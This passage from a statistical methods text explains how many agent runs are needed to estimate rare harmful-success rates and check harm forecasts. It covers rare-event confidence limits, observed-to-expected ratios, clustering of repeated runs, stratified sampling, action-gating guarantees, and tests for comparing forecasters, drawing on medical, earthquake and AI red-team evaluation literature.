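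This precision depends almost entirely on the number of harmful successes, not the number of runs. With 180 harmful successes, the relative error is 7.4% for 10,000 runs and 7.5% for 180,000. The extra harmless runs show that harm is rarer, but they do not help the evaluator tell whether a forecast is off by a tenth or by a half.

### Seeing one and seeing none

If the rate of harmful success is p and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing none in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the evaluator needs

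n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

A 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful success takes 165 runs if the rate is 1.8% and 2,995 if it is 0.1%. Kaur (2026) makes the same calculation in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* for tests that try to provoke harmful answers from AI models. The largest of the paper's eight test suites had 2,100 prompts. A model that gives harmful answers to 0.1% of such prompts would have a 12% chance of completing that suite without giving one. On AdvBench, a popular suite of 520 prompts, the chance would be 59%.

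If n runs produce no harmful successes, solving the same equation, (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, for p gives a 95% upper limit on the rate. Because ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small p, this limit is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. After 200 runs without a harmful success, for example, the limit is 1.5%, which counts against a forecast of 1.8% but not one of 1%. The limit is one-sided. A two-sided 95% interval, like the one used earlier for small groups, has an upper limit of about 3.7/n because it allows only a 2.5% chance of error at each end.

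The rule is standard in drug safety. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975 and explains that it also works for subgroups. If 1,000 runs include no harmful successes, but only 200 of them had access to customer records, the limit is 0.3% overall and 1.5% for runs with access. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for samples of more than 30 and warns researchers to ask how thoroughly a study looked for harm. The warning applies to agents too, because a judge that misses leaks will count runs with leaks as harmless.

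Clean results become less informative as harm becomes rarer. Kaur compares a model with a harm rate of 0.1% with one at 0.05%. On 520 prompts, the safer model has a 77% chance of a clean result and the other has a 59% chance, so a clean result does little to distinguish them. It would take about 4,600 prompts for a clean result to be ten times as likely at the lower rate as at the higher one. For rates of 1% and 0.5%, 458 prompts would be enough.

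When some harmful successes occur, the evaluator can use an exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) upper limit. The 95% limit is the highest rate that would still give at least a 5% chance of seeing that few harmful successes or fewer. For a 90% limit, the chance is 10%. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) lists 90% limits for several sample sizes. With 300 cases, the limit is 0.8% after no events, 1.3% after one and 3.1% after five.

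### Estimating the observed-to-expected ratio

An upper limit shows that harm is not too common, but a calibration check must also show whether harm is as common as forecast. This requires a reasonably precise observed-to-expected ratio.

The evaluator knows the expected count before the runs start, so only the observed count varies by chance. Its standard deviation is √(np(1 − p)), and its average is np. Errors in a ratio are easier to handle on a logarithmic scale, where a small change in the count matters in proportion to its size. Dividing the standard deviation by the average gives

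standard error of ln(observed / expected) = √((1 − p) / (np)).

The 95% interval runs from the ratio divided by some factor f to the ratio multiplied by f, where ln f is 1.96 standard errors. The number of runs needed for a chosen f is therefore

n = ((1 − p) / p) × (1.96 / ln f)².

For a factor of 1.25, ln f is 0.223 and the last term is 77.2. Multiplying 77.2 by 0.982/0.018 gives about 4,200 runs, and multiplying it by 0.999/0.001 gives about 77,000.

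| Precision of the ratio | Harmful successes needed | Runs at 1.8% | Runs at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within a factor of 2 | 8 | 440 | 8,000 |
| Within a factor of 1.5 | 23 | 1,300 | 23,000 |
| Within a factor of 1.25 | 77 | 4,200 | 77,000 |
| Within a factor of 1.1 | 420 | 23,000 | 420,000 |

Forecaster B's true ratio is 1.8. With 440 runs, a typical interval for B would be 0.9 to 3.6. This includes 1, so it would not show that the forecast is wrong. With 4,200 runs, the interval would be about 1.4 to 2.3.

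A precise estimate is not the same as a good chance of detecting an error. *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models* treats the two as separate goals with separate formulas. If the true ratio is exactly 1.25, the interval from 4,200 runs will exclude 1 only about half the time. An 80% chance of excluding it takes twice as many runs, about 8,600 at 1.8% and 157,000 at 0.1%. (Deciding which of two forecasters is better requires a different calculation.)

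The evaluator has to guess p in advance and may guess too high. If the true rate is 0.9% instead of 1.8%, 4,200 runs will produce only about 38 harmful successes, and the ratio will be accurate to within a factor of 1.37. The evaluator can keep the intended precision by continuing until a fixed number of harmful successes, such as 77, has occurred, but then can't know in advance how many runs that will take.

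### Precision at each level of predicted success

Suppose the evaluator sorts the runs into five equal groups by predicted success and wants to estimate each group's ratio to within a factor of 1.25. If the rate of harmful successes is the same in every group, each group needs as many runs as the ungrouped check did. The total is then five times as large, or about 21,000 runs at a rate of 1.8% and 385,000 at 0.1%.

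The rate of harmful successes will usually differ between groups. In the earlier two-group example, harmful successes made up 0.1% of runs with 20% predicted success and 2.8% of runs with 80% predicted success. The first group would need 77,000 runs and the second 2,700.

An upper limit may be enough for the safest group. If the operator only needs to know that the group's rate of harmful success is below 0.5%, the evaluator can plan 950 runs and accept the group if at most one is a harmful success. An agent with a true rate of 0.1% would pass about three times in four. But passing would not show that the forecasts are calibrated, because the same result is compatible with forecasts of 0.1% and of 0.4%.

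### How many events medical researchers ask for

Medical researchers face the same problem when they test a risk model on new patients, and for years they relied on rules about the number of events. An early rule was to include at least 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without it. It was based on calculations of how many patients were needed to detect a chosen drop in performance, such as 0.1 in the AUROC, with 80% probability.

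Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, tested such rules on British medical records of more than 2 million patients. They took six models that predict heart disease or diabetes over ten years and treated each model's performance on the full data as its true performance. They then drew 10,000 random samples at each of 12 sizes, from 5 to 1,000 events, and measured how far the results differed from the true performance. Based on these results, they recommended at least 100 events, and preferably 200 or more.

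Even that can be too few to see errors among the highest-risk cases. One of the models overstated the risk for the women with the highest predicted risks. Samples with more than 100 events revealed some of this error, but even those with 1,000 did not reveal its full size. Collins and colleagues also found a published evaluation based on a single event, which reported a perfect AUROC-type score with a 95% interval from 1.00 to 1.00.

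Later researchers replaced the fixed rules with calculations for each model. In *External validation of clinical prediction models*, Snell, Archer and colleagues (2021) simulated models for outcomes with base rates from about 5% to 50%, with 50 to 800 expected events and 500 data sets for each combination. They found that precision also depends on how much the forecasts vary between patients, especially for the calibration slope, which shows whether forecasts are too extreme or too cautious. When the forecasts varied little, the 95% interval for the slope was wider than 1 even with about 500 events.

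Harm forecasts for agents may well vary little. If nearly all of a forecaster's probabilities of harmful success lie between 1.2% and 2.7%, 500 harmful successes would leave an interval for the calibration slope about 0.9 wide, so an evaluator could not tell whether the forecasts were much too extreme or much too cautious.

Snell and colleagues also worked through a model for blood clots in the leg, where 22% of patients had a clot. Estimating the observed-to-expected ratio to within about 10% required 302 events, and estimating the calibration slope equally precisely required 531. When events are rare, the same precision for the ratio requires about 380 events, or 21,000 runs at an event rate of 1.8% and 384,000 at 0.1%.

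*Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models* replaces most of the simulation with formulas. For a standard error of 0.15, the formulas give 50 to 100 events to measure overall bias and 40 to 280 to measure the slope, depending on the base rate and how well the model ranks patients. With a base rate of 10%, for example, measuring the slope takes 202 events if the AUROC is 0.64 and 51 if it is 0.80.

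Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, applied such formulas to a model that predicts which hospital patients with covid-19 will deteriorate. They needed 423 patients with 182 events for the ratio, and 408 events for the slope. The ratio formula above also gives 423 patients. They also advise researchers to simulate many data sets of the planned size from the model's own forecasts and draw a calibration curve for each, to see how much the curves vary. With 100 patients and about 43 events, curves for a perfectly calibrated model ranged from 0% to 30% where the forecast was below 5%. An evaluator can run the same kind of simulation with joint forecasts.

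Observing 100 harmful successes would take about 5,600 runs if they occur in 1.8% of runs, and 100,000 if they occur in 0.1%. This would give the ratio to within a factor of about 1.21. Observing 200 would take twice as many runs and reduce the factor to 1.15. *SCARCE* (2026), a method for estimating rare failures of AI systems, uses the same formula, 100 divided by the failure rate, for the number of runs that plain random sampling needs.

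The simpler formulas should also apply to agents, because the count of a rare event behaves the same way whatever the event is. The results for slopes are less certain to apply, because the outcomes in these studies occurred in at least 2.7% of patients and nobody appears to have checked the recommendations at rates as low as 0.1%.

### Repeated runs of the same task

All the figures so far assume independent runs, but repeated runs of the same task usually are not independent. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how similar they are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than runs of different tasks, and 1 if every run of a task has the same outcome. With a harmful-success rate of 1.8% and ρ = 0.3, the chance that another run of the same task is also a harmful success, once one has occurred, is

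0.018 + 0.3 × 0.982 = 31%.

With m runs per task, the variance of the observed rate is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be with independent runs. This factor is called the design effect. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) uses this formula for repeated tests of AI coding tools. With five runs per task and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2. Estimating the ratio to within a factor of 1.25 then takes about 9,300 runs instead of 4,200 at a rate of 1.8%, and about 170,000 instead of 77,000 at a rate of 0.1%.

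Each additional run of the same task adds less information. Five runs are worth 5/2.2 = 2.3 independent runs, and 50 are worth 3.2. No number of runs can be worth more than 1/ρ, which is 3.3 here. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) demonstrates this limit for language models that rate the same item repeatedly. On one benchmark, ten ratings were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

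Existing measurements of the correlation ρ for agents are for success, not for harmful success. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran two search agents 64 times on each question in GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require reasoning and tools. They found that ρ ranged from 0.304, for GPT-4o on the hardest questions, to 0.774, for GPT-5 on easier ones. At 0.774, five runs per task would have a design effect of 4.1. For harmful successes, ρ could be higher or lower, and a small pilot study would contain too few harmful successes to measure it well.

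Mustahsan and colleagues also show why an evaluator with a fixed number of runs should spread them over as many tasks as possible. If the variance between tasks is five times the variance between runs of the same task, 100 tasks with 4 runs each give a standard error 68% lower than 10 tasks with 40 runs each.

A calibration check is affected only by the correlation that the forecasts don't explain. If a forecaster correctly gives one task a 30% chance of harmful success and most others almost none, repeated harm on the first task is expected and adds no extra error to the ratio. A forecaster such as A, who gives every task the same probability, explains none of the correlation. The evaluator should therefore estimate ρ from the gaps between outcomes and forecasts.

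The design effect is suitable for adjusting standard errors but not for computing exact confidence limits. Kaur warns against dividing the number of runs by it and putting the result into the Clopper–Pearson formula, which requires a whole number of independent trials. A beta-binomial model, which gives each task its own rate drawn from a common distribution, is a better option. Under this model, with five runs per task, ρ = 0.3 and an average rate of 1.8%, reaching a 95% chance of at least one harmful success takes 55 tasks, or 275 runs. Multiplying the 165 runs needed under independence by the design effect of 2.2 would have given 363.

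Reports should also state what they count. In an example Kaur discusses, Anthropic tested its model Claude 2 on 328 prompts, with five responses to each, and reported that four prompts produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. The 95% interval for the share of such prompts is 0.3% to 3.1%. The share of harmful responses matters more to users, but we cannot calculate it because Anthropic did not report how many responses were harmful.

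### Running the risky tasks more often

An evaluator who knows which tasks are risky can collect harmful successes faster by running those tasks more often. The evaluator then needs to reweight the results so that each kind of task counts in proportion to its share of real use. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) traces this kind of correction to a 1952 paper by Horvitz and Thompson.

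Suppose 10% of tasks account for 80% of harmful successes, and the overall rate is 1.8%. The rate is then 0.8 × 1.8% / 0.1 = 14.4% on the risky tasks and 0.2 × 1.8% / 0.9 = 0.4% on the others. In a random sample of 2,000 runs, the variance of the estimated rate is

0.018 × 0.982 / 2,000 = 8.8 × 10⁻⁶.

If the evaluator instead spends 1,000 runs on each kind of task, the estimated overall rate is 0.1 times the observed rate on risky tasks plus 0.9 times the observed rate on the others. Its variance is

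0.1² × 0.144 × 0.856 / 1,000 + 0.9² × 0.004 × 0.996 / 1,000 = 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ + 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ = 4.5 × 10⁻⁶.

This is about half the variance of the random sample, so the 2,000 runs give as much precision as nearly 4,000 random ones. To compute the observed-to-expected ratio, the evaluator must weight the forecasts the same way as the outcomes.

The number of harmful successes rises about fourfold, from 36 to 148, but the variance stays above a quarter of its earlier value. Nearly all of the additional harmful successes come from the risky tasks, which have a small weight. The other tasks now contribute only 4 harmful successes, down from about 7, and each has nine times the weight of one from a risky task. Those 4 account for 72% of the remaining variance.

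| Runs on risky tasks, out of 2,000 | Expected harmful successes | Variance compared with a random sample |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 36 | 0.90 |
| 764 | 115 | 0.48 |
| 1,000 | 148 | 0.50 |
| 1,800 | 260 | 1.90 |

Devoting 90% of the runs to risky tasks produces the largest number of harmful successes but the least precise estimate. The best split puts 764 runs on risky tasks. It follows Neyman allocation, which gives each group a number of runs proportional to its size times the standard deviation of the outcome within it (*TS-Neyman*, 2026).

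The rule depends on these standard deviations, which are hard to estimate when harm is rare. A pilot of 100 runs on the safer tasks would have a 67% chance of containing no harmful successes. In that case, the estimated standard deviation would be zero and the rule would assign those tasks no further runs, even though they produce a fifth of all harmful successes. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* cites work showing that a small pilot can make Neyman allocation worse than an equal split.

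An equal split can also increase the variance if the evaluator misjudges which tasks are risky. If the supposedly risky tasks account for only 40% of harmful successes instead of 80%, spending half the runs on them gives a variance 16% higher than a random sample would. Gains on ordinary benchmarks have been modest. In one experiment, *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) estimated a model's score on a question-answering benchmark with about 84% of the squared error of uniform sampling. Oversampling would help more if harmful successes are much more concentrated than wrong answers, which they may be.

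More ambitious methods change the agent instead of the mix of tasks. The evaluator makes harm more likely, for example by weakening the model's safety training, and then weights each run by its probability under the original agent divided by its probability under the altered one. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that the estimate can become useless even though harm occurs more often. If the altered agent rarely causes one of the kinds of harm that the original does, the few runs with that kind of harm get enormous weights.

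*SCARCE* builds on a different method, which splits a rare event into a chain of more common steps, each with a probability of about 10% given the one before. An event with a probability of 0.1% then takes three steps, and the number of runs needed grows with the number of steps instead of with one divided by the event's probability. The method requires measuring how close a harmless run came to causing harm, which is difficult, and *SCARCE* tries to learn such a measure from data. These methods estimate the overall rate of harm, so the evaluator would need to adapt them to check forecasts for separate groups.

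### What a guarantee costs

Some operators want a guarantee that harm among the runs or actions they allow will stay below a fixed limit. Methods that make almost no assumptions can provide this guarantee, but they need far more data when harm is rare.

*CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the need for many runs with a simulation from October 2026. CASEL is a software layer that decides whether each action an agent proposes can go ahead directly or needs a check, a sandbox trial or human approval. The researchers scored each failed action from 0 to 1 by severity and each successful action 0. They wanted a threshold for direct execution that kept the average score of directly executed actions below a chosen limit, with 90% confidence.

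To find it, they took one action from each of 40,000 simulated runs, because actions within a run are not independent. They then added a safety margin to the observed average:

√(ln(K/δ) / (2n)).

Here K is the number of thresholds tried (20), δ is the permitted chance of error (0.1) and n is the number of directly executed actions, about 69% of the 40,000 records. The margin is about 0.010, roughly twice the true average harm of 0.0048. The method could not certify any limit below 0.014, so an operator who required a limit of 0.01 would have had to forbid direct execution, even though the true average harm was well below that limit. With 160,000 records, the margin halved and the method could certify a limit of 0.009.

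The margin is so large because it comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes only that the scores are independent and lie between 0 and 1. It therefore has to cover the most variable case, in which half the actions score 0 and half score 1. A yes-or-no outcome with a rate of 0.48% has about a fiftieth of that variance, so an exact binomial limit gives a smaller margin. If the harm labels in CASEL's simulation had been yes-or-no with the same average, the margin from the exact limit would have been only about 0.001.

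Zhou and Wang (2026), in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, compare Hoeffding's inequality with the exact limit when no errors occur. To certify an error rate below α with confidence 1 − δ, Hoeffding's inequality requires ln(1/δ) / (2α²) clean cases, while the exact limit requires ln(1/δ) / ln(1/(1 − α)). For harmful successes at 95% confidence, these formulas give the following numbers of clean runs.

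| Limit to certify | Exact binomial | Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8% | 165 | 4,600 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1.5 million |

Exact binomial limits work only for yes-or-no labels. For graded harm, Zhou and Wang recommend a "betting" limit, which treats each case as a bet against the claim that average harm is at least some value and rejects that value once the imaginary winnings are large enough. In a test with 200 cases and a true error rate of 10%, the average upper limit was 18.7% with Hoeffding's inequality, 15.6% with betting and 14.3% with the exact binomial method.

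All three methods depend on future cases resembling those already tested. Zhou and Wang simulated six groups of cases with different error rates and set limits that should fail at most 10% of the time. When they mixed all six groups into both the calibration and the test data, the exact method's limits failed in at most 1% of trials. When they calibrated on three groups and tested on the other three, the limits failed in 11% to 30% of trials.

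## Deciding which of two forecasters is better from few harmful runs

The forecaster with the better average score on one batch of runs may still be the worse forecaster. In the running example, A states the true probabilities and B does not, yet over 1,600 runs B would have the better average Brier score about a quarter of the time.

### The paired comparison

The evaluator scores both forecasters on every run, subtracts A's score from B's and averages the differences. Lower scores are better, so a positive average favours A. If d̄ is the average difference over n runs and s is the standard deviation of the differences, the 95% interval is

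d̄ ± 1.96 × s / √n.

If the whole interval is above zero, A is better, and if it is all below zero, B is better. If it contains zero, the evaluator cannot tell which is better. With the log score, a typical interval for A and B after 1,600 runs is 0.002 to 0.013, so the evaluator concludes that A is better. After 400 runs it is −0.003 to 0.018, which contains zero, so the evaluator cannot tell.

Scoring both forecasters on the same runs removes most of the noise from the comparison, because a harmful run gives both of them a bad score. The log scores of A and B have a correlation of 0.98, and the variance of their difference is 0.0116. If the evaluator scored each forecaster on a separate batch of runs, that variance would be 0.55, and an equally reliable comparison would take 47 times as many runs. The gain is usually smaller. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this pairing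 for comparing language models and gives an example where a correlation of 0.5 reduces the variance by a third.

Pairing requires both forecasters to forecast every run. Some earthquake forecasting experiments let forecasters leave out regions. Serafini and colleagues suggest that average Brier scores still allow a comparison in that case, since each average measures the distance from a perfect forecast. But a forecaster who skips the unpredictable runs will get a better average without being more skilled. It is safer to require a forecast for every run, or to fill gaps with base rates fixed in advance.

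Even large contests often fail to show which forecaster is better. Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question in summer 2026, with a P value of 0.935. If the teams were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur 93.5% of the time. The professionals' larger lead of 8.9 points in the last quarter of 2024 was not statistically significant either.

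This verdict does not mean that the forecasters are equally good. To show that they are close enough to treat as equal, the evaluator has to choose in advance the largest difference that would not matter, and the whole interval has to lie within that distance of zero. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses such equivalence tests to compare versions of a model.

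### The Diebold–Mariano test

The usual test for a difference between forecasters comes from a 1995 paper by the economists Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano. Its statistic is

t = √n × d̄ / σ̂,

where σ̂² estimates the variance of the differences, allowing for dependence between them. If the forecasters have equal expected scores, t approximately follows a standard normal distribution in large samples, so a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level. For independent runs, σ̂ is the ordinary standard deviation and the test agrees with the interval above.

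Economists usually apply the test to forecasts made over time, where one period's error carries over into the next, so they add to the variance twice the covariance between each difference and the ones shortly before it. *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* (Coroneo and Iacone, 2024) shows that the test loses power as this dependence grows. Past a certain point it has no power, and it also rejects the hypothesis of equal accuracy when it is true. An agent's runs could depend on each other in this way if, for instance, an outage affects a whole week of them.

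More often, the dependence comes from repeated runs of the same task. Miller's standard error for paired differences in groups handles this:

standard error = (1/n) × √(sum over tasks of (sum of d − d̄ over the task's runs)²).

The statistic is then d̄ divided by this standard error. Adding up the deviations within a task before squaring them gives more weight to deviations in the same direction. If five runs of one task each have a difference 0.1 above average, they contribute 0.25 to the sum, compared with 0.05 if treated as independent. For scores of single models, Miller found that grouping made the standard error 1.1 times as large on one reading test and three times as large on another. Once the evaluator has measured the intraclass correlation of the score differences, they can use the design effect from the previous section to calculate how many more runs the comparison needs.

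An overall test can also miss opposite results on different kinds of task, such as when A is better on web tasks and B is better on programming. *Equal Predictive Ability Tests Based on Panel Data* (2020) gives a second test for this case, which checks whether two forecasters are equally accurate in each of several groups.

### How many runs it takes to separate A from B

For an 80% chance of a significant result, the expected value of t has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80, where 0.84 is the point that a standard normal variable falls below 80% of the time. For independent runs, this gives

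n = 2.80² × variance / mean² = 7.85 × variance / mean²,

where the mean and variance are those of the score difference in a single run. Miller gives a more general formula for comparing two models. The table applies the simple version to A and B, with each entry showing B's score minus A's.

| Outcome | True rate | Log score | Brier score, four outcomes | Brier score, harmful success only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
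| Harmful success | 1.8% | 0.588 | 0.0157 | 0.0158 |
| Harmless success | 48.2% | −0.0165 | −0.0163 | −0.0002 |
| Harmful failure | 0.2% | −1.609 | −0.0163 | −0.0002 |
| Harmless failure | 49.8% | 0.0162 | 0.0157 | −0.0002 |
| *Mean* | | 0.00749 | 0.000256 | 0.000064 |
| *Variance* | | 0.0116 | 0.000256 | 0.00000453 |
| *Runs needed* | | 1,600 | 30,600 | 8,700 |

The four-outcome Brier score needs 19 times as many runs as the log score. Because A and B agree on both marginals, their Brier scores differ only in the "exactly one" penalty described earlier. A gives "exactly one" a probability of 48.4%, and B gives it 50%. Ordinary successes and failures largely determine that penalty, so the evaluator is in effect trying to tell a 48.4% chance from a 50% chance. With 1,600 runs, an evaluator using the Brier score has only a 9% chance of reaching a verdict for A.

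Under the log score, by contrast, 98% of the variance comes from the 2% of runs that are harmful, which are the runs where A and B really disagree. Applying the Brier score to harmful success alone also removes the noise from ordinary successes and failures. This cuts the average gap to a quarter, but it cuts the variance to less than a fiftieth.

The calculation assumes that A's probabilities are correct. If B's were correct instead, an evaluator using the log score would need about 2,200 runs for an 80% chance of a verdict for B. An evaluator who doesn't know which forecaster is right should plan for the larger of the two run counts.

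### Checking the normal approximation

On average, 1,600 runs contain 29 harmful successes and 3 harmful failures, so a normal distribution may describe the average difference poorly. If the two counts are treated as roughly Poisson, A has about a 78% chance of a favourable verdict, close to the intended 80%. But the verdict depends heavily on a few runs. A's chance is about 93% if three harmful failures occur and about 45% if five do.

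The evaluator should therefore simulate the whole comparison before starting. One simulation draws outcomes for 1,600 runs from A's probabilities, computes the verdict, repeats this several thousand times and counts how often each verdict occurs. A second should do the same with B's probabilities. If tasks have repeated runs, both simulations need to reproduce the similarity between runs of the same task.

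The interval can be badly wrong when the sample is small. Suppose the evaluator compares the conditional harm forecasts, 3.6% for A and 2% for B, on 50 successful runs. If A's forecast is correct, there is a 16% chance that none of the 50 is harmful. B then scores better by the same amount on every run, so the estimated standard deviation is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point below zero, which would imply complete certainty that B is better.

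### When the log score loses its advantage

The log score needs so few runs here because A and B disagree about rare outcomes. But forecaster C is wrong only about the success rate, and telling A from C takes about 770 runs with the log score and 800 with the Brier score.

A single near-zero forecast can also undo A's advantage. Over 1,600 runs, A's expected total lead over B is 12 points, and t is about 2.8. Suppose that on one run that ended in harmful failure, A had stated 0.0001% instead of 0.2%. A's lead would fall to 4.4 points, and the variance would rise more than fivefold because this one difference is so large. With t down to about 0.4, the evaluator could no longer tell the forecasters apart. A's Brier score would hardly change.

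A deserves the penalty for stating 0.0001% if it really believed that harmful failure was almost impossible. But if A is a language model that rounded its answer to zero, the penalty mostly measures its rounding. Reporting the comparison with and without the most influential run shows whether the result depends on that run.

### Exact intervals for rare events

Serafini and colleagues calculated how often such comparisons are conclusive for earthquake forecasts. Their simplest case has 10,000 places, each with the same small chance of an earthquake. One forecaster gives each place a 0.1% chance and the other gives a third of that, so they expect 10 and 3.3 earthquakes in total.

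When two forecasters each give the same probability every time, the score difference has only two possible values, Δ₁ if the event happens and Δ₀ if it does not. The expected difference is therefore

Δ₀ + p × (Δ₁ − Δ₀),

where p is the true rate of the event. Serafini and colleagues compute the exact Clopper–Pearson interval for p and put its two ends into this formula, which gives an interval for the score difference without a normal approximation.

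One forecast can be judged better than the other only if the interval for p excludes the rate at which their expected scores would be equal. This rate is 0.067% for the Brier score, midway between the two forecasts, and 0.061% for the log score. After 12 earthquakes the interval starts at 0.062%, so the higher forecast can be judged better under the log score but not yet under the Brier score. After 13 it starts at 0.069%, and the higher forecast can be judged better under both. The lower forecast can be judged better under both scores only if there are fewer than two earthquakes.

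Most data sets of this size are therefore inconclusive. When the higher forecast is true, the Brier score correctly favours it 20.8% of the time and the log score 30.3%. Each has a 0.05% chance of favouring the wrong forecast. When the lower forecast is true, each score correctly favours it about 15% of the time. By the formula used for A and B, an 80% chance of correctly favouring the higher forecast would take about 51,000 trials with the log score and 71,000 with the Brier score. Comparing forecasts would be just as hard if harmful successes occurred in 0.1% of an agent's runs, even if one forecast were three times the other.

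The exact method works for A and B under the Brier score because the difference between their scores can take only two values. It does not work for the log score, where the difference can take four values, or for forecasts that vary between runs. Serafini and colleagues used normal intervals for varying forecasts and tested them in simulations based on a five-year earthquake forecast for Italy. The 95% intervals for the log score contained the true difference between 88% and 96% of the time, usually less than 95%. The Brier score intervals were too unreliable to use.

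### Why extra weight on harm rarely helps

Harmful runs carry most of the information, but giving them more weight may not produce a verdict sooner. *Forecaster's Dilemma* tested proper scores that emphasise extreme values. In one simulation, the observations followed a normal distribution. One forecaster stated that distribution, and the other stated one with heavier tails. The Diebold–Mariano test was generally no better at identifying the right forecaster with weighted scores than with the ordinary log score, and it had much less power when the weighted scores covered only the far tail.

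This follows from Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson's theorem that the most powerful test of one fully specified distribution against another compares the probabilities that the two give to the observed data. The logarithm of their ratio is the sum of the log score differences, so any other score discards some of the evidence or weights it less efficiently. The table shows the effect on A and B, using weights from earlier sections.

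| Score | Average gap | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Log score | 0.0075 | 1,600 |
| Log score, harm part multiplied by ten on successful runs | 0.0313 | 5,100 |
| Censored log score, which merges the two kinds of failure | 0.0026 | 7,100 |
| Brier score | 0.000256 | 30,600 |
| Brier score, harmful success weighted by ten | 0.000832 | 8,000 |

Multiplying the harm part by ten makes the gap between the two forecasters' scores four times as large, but it triples the number of runs needed to tell which is better because the noise grows even more than the gap. The Brier score does benefit from weighting because it otherwise gives rare outcomes very little influence.

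The theorem applies only when one of the two forecasters is right, and its optimal test sets its threshold from the two forecasts themselves. Testing B's exact probabilities against A's in this way would take only about 570 runs. But rejecting B's probabilities would not show that A's are better, which is why the Diebold–Mariano test needs more data. The theorem also assumes that errors about every outcome matter. If the evaluator cares only about successful runs and has no view about the two kinds of failure, Holzmann and Klar prove that the most powerful test uses the censored score.

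*Forecaster's Dilemma* also includes a simulation in which weighting seemed to help. The true distribution was normal, neither forecaster was exactly right, and each data set had 100 observations. As the weights moved further into the tail, two of the three weighted scores identified the better forecaster more often. When the true distribution had a heavy tail, the same two scores increasingly favoured the worse forecaster. With no observations in the tail, a weighted score favours whichever forecaster gave the tail less probability, whether or not that was correct. An evaluator who scores only harm on a small batch of runs will similarly tend to favour the forecaster who predicts less harm.

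### Comparing many forecasters

Ten forecasters make 45 pairs. If all ten were equally good, testing each pair at the 5% level would produce about two false verdicts on average. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, corrects for every pairwise comparison, including those the user would not have reported. It has two methods for doing this. Holm's procedure sorts the P values and compares the smallest with 0.05/45, the next with 0.05/44 and so on, stopping at the first that is too large. This keeps the chance of any false verdict at 5% or less. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of its verdicts that are false.

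Correcting for multiple comparisons increases the number of runs needed. At the strictest of Holm's thresholds, separating A from B with the log score takes about 3,500 runs instead of 1,600. An evaluator who only wants to know whether any of nine new forecasters beats the current one makes nine comparisons instead of 45, and needs about 2,700 runs at the strictest threshold.

The winner of a large contest is also partly lucky. If ten independent forecasters were all as good as a benchmark, the best of them would still appear about 1.5 standard errors ahead of it. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of the field, describes tests by White and Hansen that account for this "data snooping" by testing all the forecasters together against the benchmark.

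Scoring forecasters against each other creates a different problem, which more data cannot solve. Serafini and colleagues found that the bias of the parimutuel gambling score, described earlier, grows with the number of forecasters. Suppose the true rate is 0.1%, one forecaster states it, and the average forecast of everyone except a new entrant is 0.11%. With three forecasters in total, a new entrant who states any rate between 0.08% and 0.1% has a better expected score than the forecaster who states the true rate. With ten, the range widens to between 0.01% and 0.1%. The Brier and log scores avoid this problem because nobody's score depends on who else takes part.

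Pairwise tests can also give circular results, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Serafini and colleagues mention such a case among earthquake models. Ranking forecasters by average score cannot give a circular result if they are all scored on the same runs, which is another reason to require complete forecasts.

### Looking at the results before the planned end

The calculations so far assume that the evaluator fixes the number of runs in advance and tests once. In practice, people watch the scores accumulate and may stop when one forecaster is ahead. If two forecasters are equally good and the evaluator tests for a difference at the 5% level after each fifth of the runs, the chance of at least one false positive is about 14%, and it rises with more tests.

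An evaluator who plans to check the results only a few times can divide the 5% among the checks, for instance by testing at the 1% level five times. For continuous monitoring, *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2021) provides a confidence sequence, a series of intervals, one after each run, with a 95% chance that every interval contains the true average difference up to that run. The evaluator can then check as often as they like, stop at any time, or extend the evaluation if the result is unclear.

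The guarantee comes from a betting argument. A bettor starts with one unit of money and bets on each run that A is better than B. The bets are set so that if A has never been better on average, the bettor's expected total cannot exceed one unit. The chance of ever reaching 40 units is then at most 1 in 40, or 2.5%. A second bettor does the same for B, which brings the total allowed chance of error to 5%. The forecaster whose bettor reaches 40 units first is judged better.

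This flexibility requires wider intervals. If the variance of the differences were known, the simplest boundary in the paper would make the interval at least 1.55 times as wide as an ordinary one, so the same precision would take about 2.4 times as many runs. The evaluator may still be able to stop early if the difference is clear. Choe and Ramdas compared forecasts for 25,165 baseball games from the website FiveThirtyEight with those from Las Vegas betting odds. Under the Brier score, the intervals favoured the betting odds from about the 10,000th game onwards.

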